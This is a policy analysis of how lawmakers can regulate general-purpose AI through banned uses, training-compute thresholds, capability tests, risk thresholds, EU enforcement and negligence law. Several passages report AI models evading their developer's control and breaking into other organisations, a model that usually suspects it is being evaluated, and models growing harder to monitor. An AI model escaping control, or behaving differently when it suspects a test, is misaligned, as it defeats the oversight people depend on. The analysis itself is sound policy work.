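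Developers can add or remove banned uses quickly because they don't need anyone's vote. OpenAI and Anthropic have each revised their lists at least about once a year. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. A powerful customer can also press a developer to drop restrictions. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

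A developer that runs its own model has an advantage over the police because every request passes through its servers. It can train the model to refuse, scan conversations with automated classifiers and close accounts, as Anthropic did when it found hackers using Claude. But closing an account is a mild penalty for someone who can open another, and Meta cannot cut off someone who runs Llama on their own computer.

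A company may also fail to enforce a ban it has listed. xAI's policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people when Grok began publicly generating images that undressed them. Grok lacked a filter to block these images, and only xAI could have added one.

### Drafting a ban for a product that does everything

Texas's "sole intent" wording would almost certainly not cover Grok, and neither would the sole-purpose ban that Kendall first described. A "primary purpose" test probably wouldn't cover it either. The reasonable-person test that Britain adopted might, depending on how xAI promoted and ran the feature. A ban can cover a general-purpose product only if the supplier cannot avoid it by pointing to the product's other uses.

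Dropping the purpose test creates a new difficulty, because a general-purpose model can produce nearly anything if someone tries hard enough. Britain addresses this with a reasonable-steps defence, and the EU by requiring adequate safeguards. Both give suppliers less certainty than the Texas Act does, and no court has yet settled how much filtering is enough.

A ban also works better when it names something an outsider can recognise. A prosecutor can show a jury a fake nude picture, but people don't agree on when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy. Legislators who cannot define a use precisely can still attach light duties to a broad definition, as California did for companion chatbots. An outright ban using the same definition would block a lot of harmless conversation.

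Lawmakers can also ban a narrower part of the conduct. Another California law, AB 489, bars AI systems from using titles or phrases that imply they hold a healthcare licence. This ban is as easy to apply to a general assistant as to a therapy app, because anyone can check the transcript to see whether the chatbot called itself a psychologist. However, an assistant that gives the same advice without the title does not break the law.

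## Can computing power mark out the models to regulate?

A legislature can avoid listing uses by regulating models directly, but it then has to decide which models to include. The EU, California and New York all look at how much computation went into training. A developer can estimate this without knowing how people will use the model. It can also do so before the model's abilities can be tested, because it has to plan the training and reserve the chips before the model exists. The European Commission expects developers to make the estimate before the main training run starts. Once they can foresee that a model will cross the EU's threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

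### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, the usual estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the training software runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backward to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

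A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, puts its training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

A developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the example would take about 53 days.

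The formula can mislead for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the smaller parameter count gives the correct estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the larger one gives 6 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ for a model that used slightly more than 10²⁵.

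### The EU's test

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data, but not safety testing or failed experiments. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

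The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It cannot cite its safeguards for this, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission also expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise over time. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations was at the frontier in 2023, but its developer would have a good case for an exemption in 2026.

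The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training computation, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
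- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

A company that modifies someone else's model may not know how much computation the original training took, so it may be unable to apply the Commission's one-third rule for becoming a provider. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission admits that few modifications are this large today. It reasons that more computation usually changes a model more, but computation is a poor guide to one important change, the removal of safeguards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that anyone who has a model's parameters can often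 do this with very little computation.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models". These are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and their training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. Counting integer operations prevents a developer from escaping the law by switching away from floating-point arithmetic. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

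New York's RAISE Act now has the same two tests, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The version the governor signed in December 2025 defined a large developer by its spending on computation, with a threshold of $100 million. PYMNTS reports that it also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs. An amendment that became law on 27 March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and dropped the coverage of distilled models. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

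The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that fine-tunes someone else's very large model therefore seems to be outside the Act, even if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which would make it a provider in the EU. Companies that only host models or build applications on them are also outside, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

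| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁵ (a presumption) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Company test | None | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can change the line? | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature | The legislature |

The EU's threshold is the easiest to change, because the Commission can change it unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must adjust it "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, but the amended Act still had the original 10²⁵ at the end of July 2026. The Commission has raised the lower threshold it uses to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. It first proposed 10²², as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records, then settled on 10²³ after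 finding that the smaller examples were mostly academic research models.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must do something similar from 2028. The office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the Act does not expressly let it change the threshold. So far New York has changed its tests only once, before they applied to anyone.

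### The case for a first filter

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential early paper, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulating the most capable models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. Since nobody could say in advance which models would be dangerous, they suggested training computation as a simple starting point and gave 10²⁶ operations as an example. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure for its reporting requirements in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

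Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more modest version in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They treat computation as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a sufficient basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. On this view, a fairly inaccurate line can still be useful if it puts little burden on the developers of harmless models above it and regulators have another way to catch dangerous models below it. The EU can exempt models above its line and add models below it. California and New York can do neither, although their higher line and revenue test mean that they affect fewer companies.

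Ball, a policy researcher who opposes regulation by model, gives another reason to watch the largest models. New abilities usually appear in them first, so governments that study them can see early what many more people will soon have. A computing threshold set for this purpose doesn't have to cover every later model with the same abilities. But it gives governments only a warning, and they still need another way to deal with the cheaper models that follow.

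### How many models cross the lines?

Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, from a dozen developers. It estimated that only two exceeded 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Another 22 models were probably below 10²⁵, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that they were above it.

These numbers are uncertain because many developers no longer publish their training computation. Epoch inferred some of the figures from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known totals. Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵, could easily be above or below the threshold. The developer can measure the total, but a regulator depends on the developer's records and may have to demand them.

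Both thresholds will cover many more models if developers keep spending more on training. A category meant for the few most advanced models would then include many ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. An Epoch AI newsletter gave the paper's projection for the start of 2027 as about 30. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

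### Capable models below the line

Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason at length before it replies. A model with 400 billion parameters uses roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as many. None of this extra computation counts towards a training threshold, although the resulting answer may be far better.

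Ball is only partly right that thresholds designed before reasoning models appeared would have missed them. Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, and all three laws count the computing power this uses. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o1 and o3 were probably above 10²⁵ anyway because they build on large models. Smaller versions, such as o3-mini, were probably below it. DeepSeek's R1, which the company built on V3, was probably below it too, though it matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests in January 2025.

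Distillation is a bigger gap. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to write a trillion tokens of training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10²³ operations, and training the small model takes about 5 × 10²². The Commission counts both if the text is private, but not the 3.6 × 10²⁵ used to train the large model. The total is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, even if the small model has gained much of the large one's ability in, say, chemistry. The Commission could still designate the small model under Annex XIII. New York's original law addressed this problem, but the state dropped that provision to match California.

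Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Ball puts the gain at about 400% a year. Even at a fourfold gain, an ability that first took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take 5 × 10²⁵ a year later, below California's line, and about 3 × 10²⁴ after three years, below the EU's. Legislators can't solve this by moving the line, because raising it to spare ordinary models would miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it to catch those would cover hundreds of harmless models.

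Tools that undress women in photographs or clone a relative's voice can do a great deal of harm even if they were trained with far less computing power than the EU's line for systemic risk, which is 10²⁵ operations. The clearest examples are image generators, including one cited by the Commission that has a billion parameters and took about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of that line. Epoch found no image, audio or biology model above the line in mid-2025. A line at 10²³ would have covered at least 201 models in July 2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, but would still have missed some image generators.

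### Does computation track harm?

Wang and colleagues argue that technical measures such as computation are easy to define but often poor proxies for harm, because harm depends heavily on how people use a model. A computing threshold can miss a misinformation bot trained with little computation and catch a harmless climate model. The actual laws would not catch the climate model, because they cover only models with general abilities, and the Commission expressly excludes weather models. They are more likely to wrongly include a general chatbot that is two years behind the leading models.

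They also warn that companies will redesign their products to avoid a technical rule. When the EU regulated crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. AI developers could similarly put less computation into training and more into distillation or reasoning. They have good commercial reasons to do this anyway, so it would be hard to tell how much of the shift was due to the law.

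Wang and colleagues would still accept a technical threshold if regulating uses is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They think catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, might qualify. California and New York use their thresholds only for catastrophic risks. Computation is a poor guide to the risk of fake nudes, which would be a serious objection to relying on it alone to regulate AI but is not much of an objection to either law.

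A single computing threshold may be too crude even for biological weapons, since specialised biology models can be small. Biden's executive order therefore set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That is a sensible fix, but someone first had to identify biology as a danger. Each extra threshold of this kind requires some of the forecasting that computing thresholds were supposed to avoid.

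### Regulating the company instead

Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models. Developers now update models almost weekly, and future models may keep learning after release, so it is increasingly hard to tell one model from the next. A company is easier to identify. Rules for companies could also cover all of a developer's models, including small ones and those it uses only internally, as well as its security and research practices.

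This would close some of the gaps. A company that distilled its largest model into a small one would be responsible for both. xAI would be responsible for Grok's image generator however little computation it took to train. The models that broke into Hugging Face would also be covered, including the research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

The law still needs a test for which companies to include. Revenue is easy to check but can miss a well-funded newcomer. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 with no product on sale. If it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have only the lighter duties under California's law until its revenue passed the law's threshold.

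Spending on AI research is a better sign of what a company is trying to build. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested it as a trigger in 2025, with $1 billion a year as one possible figure. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, would combine spending with other tests. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, it would cover models above 10²⁶ operations and define a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Officials could raise the company thresholds by rule and would have to review them at least every two years. But a company with no revenue, like Safe Superintelligence, would still not count as large.

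Those who prefer to regulate models can reply that a spending test misses efficient developers, just as a computation test misses efficient models. A spending test may also impose duties on a large company's harmless products unless the rules distinguish between them, which requires looking at individual models again. Rules that target companies are hardest to apply to open-weight models. The original developer may be large enough to regulate, but someone who removes the safeguards and redistributes the model may have no company, revenue or research budget.

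## Can tests of dangerous capabilities replace a list of uses?

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. Once the model exists, its developer can test it directly, and a law could base duties on the results. This approach doesn't require predicting who will use the model or for what, but someone still has to choose which abilities to test and decide when an ability becomes dangerous.

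### From a test to a safeguard

For example, to test whether a model can find flaws in software, a tester puts a program on an isolated computer and asks the model to find a security flaw in it and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The tester then runs the exploit to see whether it works. These tests range in difficulty from small programs with planted flaws to real, well-defended software whose flaws nobody knows yet. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, which the tester can compare with a human professional's score.

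The developer checks the result against a threshold it set beforehand. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines two levels of cybersecurity capability. A model can reach the lower level, "High", by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. It can reach "Critical" by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development too.

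For this ability, the safeguards might include training the model to refuse to help with attacks, scanning requests with classifiers, or selling access only to customers the developer has vetted. Refusing everyone would hinder people who repair software, because they need to find the same flaws that attackers do.

### How much risk is too much?

OpenAI's two levels describe what a model can do, not how much harm the company is willing to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight-hour.

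Koessler and colleagues would use a risk threshold to work out where the capability threshold belongs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $1 billion. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a criminal group gets hold of the model and tries such an attack, and that a working exploit leads to a loss of that size one time in ten. If the model produces a working exploit with probability *p*, it raises the yearly chance by

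0.1 × *p* × 0.1 = 0.01*p*

This stays within the limit as long as *p* is at most 10%, so the capability threshold is 10%. If the developer cuts the first figure from 10% to 2% by vetting its customers, the model can succeed up to 50% of the time without exceeding the limit.

The calculation is easy, but nobody has good figures to put into it. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the criminals. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates as one consideration in setting them. They also observe that companies tend to ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict.

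A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to underestimate the risk. One remedy is to divide the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, each could judge one step, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, without calculating the overall risk.

Koessler and colleagues also discuss the familiar objection that AI resembles electricity, in that its makers can neither foresee nor answer for everything people do with it. They accept this concern but reply that regulators should specify which effects count. In their view, the case for holding developers to a risk threshold is strongest when a single event could do large-scale harm and there is no company further down the supply chain to hold responsible. This is a reasonable answer, but it still requires somebody to write a list, of harms rather than uses.

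### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk but does not prescribe a method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets one out in its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. It reports that Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign.

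Before a major decision such as releasing a model, a signatory to the Code has to identify the systemic risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Under the Code, signatories are expected to define risk levels in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model as well.

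Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must then look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they compile their own list of possible risks from broad types, including risks to public health, public security and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include major accidents, harm to democratic processes, risks to public mental health, and non-consensual intimate images.

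METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its sample policy, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), mainly on this chapter. An earlier version covers the four named risks and adds exploratory research and "open-ended red-teaming", in which testers look for dangerous behaviour without a fixed question. The findings go back into the risk assessment.

Signatories must also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software other companies will build the model into and how much computing power it will have when it runs. Their assessments should therefore cover models that become dangerous only with tools and a long time to reason, even though a training-compute threshold accounts for neither.

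The search for other risks is narrower than the Code's examples suggest. Under the Act's definition, which Emergo by UL quotes, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A small image generator can make a fake nude, so that risk doesn't depend on such capabilities. Emotional reliance is a harder case, because today's chatbots are far more engaging than ELIZA, but people confided in ELIZA too. A developer could plausibly leave both risks off its list.

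### California and New York

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set and assess capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they use, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The framework must cover models they use only internally, and they must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from these models, normally every three months.

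California does not set the thresholds, so a developer could choose a lenient one and still comply, as long as it published the threshold and kept to it. Critics and competitors could then see that it was lenient, which is much of the law's purpose.

"Catastrophic risk" has a precise meaning in SB 53. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

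- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses almost the same definition and imposes similar duties to publish a framework and report on new models. Its original version set the threshold at 100 people.

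| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Must developers look for unnamed risks? | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

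These definitions affect whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The models evaded OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to California only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Code expressly counts cyberattacks among the serious security breaches that signatories should report within five days. Officials quoted by Euronext said that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public.

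### A list of harms

The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also lists, but they are shorter and list harms instead of uses. One entry, expert-level help with a biological weapon, covers a public chatbot, a laboratory assistant and an open-weight model. The developer has to consider it even if every customer has promised not to ask for such help. The entry on models evading control covers events that no customer chose, which a list of uses can hardly do.

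The drawback is that this approach leaves out smaller harms. If criminals used cloned voices to steal $2 billion in a year through thousands of separate phone calls, SB 53's definition would not cover it, because no single incident would be large enough and people would be directing the fraud. Legislators have to address fake nudes or dependence on chatbots in separate laws, as both states have done.

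The Code's open-ended search relies on developers, who see the test results and usage data first, to think of new harms. Such a search could have been useful in spring 2025, when OpenAI discovered that far more people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice than it had realised. However, developers have little incentive to search hard, because they have to assess, reduce and document any new systemic risk they discover. An outside evaluator or regulator needs to be able to ask why a risk is missing from the list.

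Specialists seem to agree on the value of outside checks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure and discrimination about 27 possible measures. Three stood out: sharing reports of incidents and security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. None of these depends on a list of uses. The survey recorded what experts believed would work and did not measure whether any of the measures had prevented harm.

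### Do the tests predict harm?

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model after internal tests indicated that it could find exploitable software flaws at scale, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. No list of banned uses would have led to the same decision, since security teams want a model that can find flaws.

Anthropic made the decision itself and chose who got access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140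 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Mythos is good evidence that tests can measure an ability but much weaker evidence that they predict harm. A tester can run an exploit and see that it works, but because Anthropic restricted the model, nobody can observe what criminals would have done with it. The difference between ability and harm is easier to see in biology. OpenAI's o3 outscored most of the expert virologists who took a laboratory troubleshooting test in spring 2025, yet no large-scale biological attack that relied on a general-purpose model is publicly known. We can't tell from the test result whether the safeguards worked, very few people want to make a biological weapon, or answering questions was never the hard part.

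Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, so a capability test is best read as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

A further problem with tests of how a model *chooses* to behave is that the model may suspect it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developer and users want, for instance by staying within its permissions. If a model nearly always suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, although the finding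 does not show that suspicion made this model behave better. Anthropic itself has said that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

This affects some of the EU's named risks more than others. A regulator can learn a lot about cyber offence from a working exploit, whether or not the model detected that it was being tested. Loss of control depends on what a model does when it has the opportunity, so a regulator would also want logs from real use and incident reports.

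### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose the fines in the table above, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. A further regulation, which took effect on 10 August, covers how developers must provide access to their models, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before it is fined, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

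Few people are available to do this work. In July the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. Soares reported that the Commission had proposed adding 38 people, depending on the EU's 2027 budget, while McNeil reported that the office was adding them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

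The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions concerned copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying.

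These questions are about how a developer runs its business, so a regulator can ask them without knowing what customers do with the models. The answers are useful for several risks. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In the autumn the AI Office followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic about the models that had broken into other organisations. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 9 October the office's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, monitoring, and AI that improves itself. By early December the Commission had not fined either company.

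If the Commission opens formal investigations, the dispute over the Act's research exemption will matter a great deal for capability tests. A dangerous ability usually appears first in an unreleased model. If the exemption covers everything that happens during testing, the Act will apply weakly at the stage when a test could still change the outcome. SB 53 avoids the dispute by explicitly covering internal use.

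In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computation. An office with 38 safety staff could not repeat every developer's tests, but it could repeat a few, and developers would not know which ones. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another campaign group, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

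### Banning an ability

Most capability thresholds trigger safeguards, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use capabilities to decide which AI to prohibit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

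The *Reason* magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that a proposed ban would cover existing AI. Any list of forbidden abilities carries this risk, because most dangerous abilities are stronger versions of useful ones. For example, a ban on models that can "find security flaws in software" would cover ordinary coding assistants. A ban on models that can break into most well-defended systems unaided would cover far fewer, but someone would have to specify the test, the tools and the pass mark. Even then, the number of models above the pass mark would grow as developers learned to reach the same ability more cheaply.

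The sponsors want to pause the development of models like today's most advanced ones, so they might not consider it a mistake to cover those models. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban, according to *Newsweek*. On that view, the objection matters only if the listed traits also cover models that nobody considers a step towards superintelligence, such as a two-year-old customer service bot.

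Mistakes do much more harm under a ban than under a duty to test. If the threshold for extra safeguards is too low, the developer of a harmless model does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but if the threshold for a ban is too low, people lose access to the model. Koessler and colleagues think that even risk thresholds, which measure harm more directly, should only inform decisions until the estimates improve. A criminal or outright ban needs a firmer threshold than one that only informs decisions.

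In November Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This would prohibit something developers do with their models, so it is closer to a ban on a use. It would be much easier to enforce than most such bans, because only a few companies can train frontier models and inspectors know where to find them. But it would be hard to word, because developers already use models to write code and run experiments for the next models. Legislators would have to decide how much of that work people must still do themselves.

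## Can developers owe a duty of care for uses they did not name?

Under a duty of care, a court or regulator decides afterwards whether the developer took reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, so no one has to choose in advance what to look for, as they must with a capability test. Manufacturers have owed such a duty for about a century. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed a woman to sue a drinks company over an alleged snail in a bottle of ginger beer. No statute named that hazard, but anyone bottling drinks could foresee that carelessness might make a customer ill.

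### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a father asks a general assistant how much of a painkiller to give his daughter. The assistant gives him an adult dose and she ends up in hospital. To win a negligence claim, the family must first show that the developer owed her a duty of care. Courts ask whether a careless developer could foreseeably hurt someone in her position. They usually also consider how closely the developer and the daughter are connected, and whether imposing a duty would be good policy.

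The family must then prove *breach*, meaning that the developer did less than a reasonable developer would have done, for example by never testing the assistant on children's doses. A wrong answer alone does not prove breach, because models make mistakes even when their developers are careful.

The next requirement is *causation*. The claim fails if the father had misread the packet and would have given the same dose anyway, or if the injury was too remote from anything the developer could have foreseen. Finally, the girl must have suffered *harm* that the law recognises. If her father had noticed the mistake in time, nobody could sue over the near miss.

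Courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact event was. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street, under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. He won because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

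Whether harm counts as foreseeable depends a great deal on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The liquid did not splash anyone, but a minute or so later a chemical reaction made it erupt and burn a man nearby. The Court of Appeal held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, so the burned man lost his claim. It is hard to see why a lamp explosion should be treated so differently.

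Negligence fits past predictions about AI better than a list of uses does, because people foresaw the kinds of harm better than the details. Weizenbaum warned about emotional reliance on chatbots fifty years ago, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable today. A developer whose model became malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code would have had a better excuse in early 2025, but would not have it now that researchers have published the effect.

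Courts are more reluctant to make a company pay for what somebody else did deliberately. They make exceptions when the defendant had a special relationship with the wrongdoer or knew of a particular danger. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person may have to take steps to protect that person.

### Hand's formula

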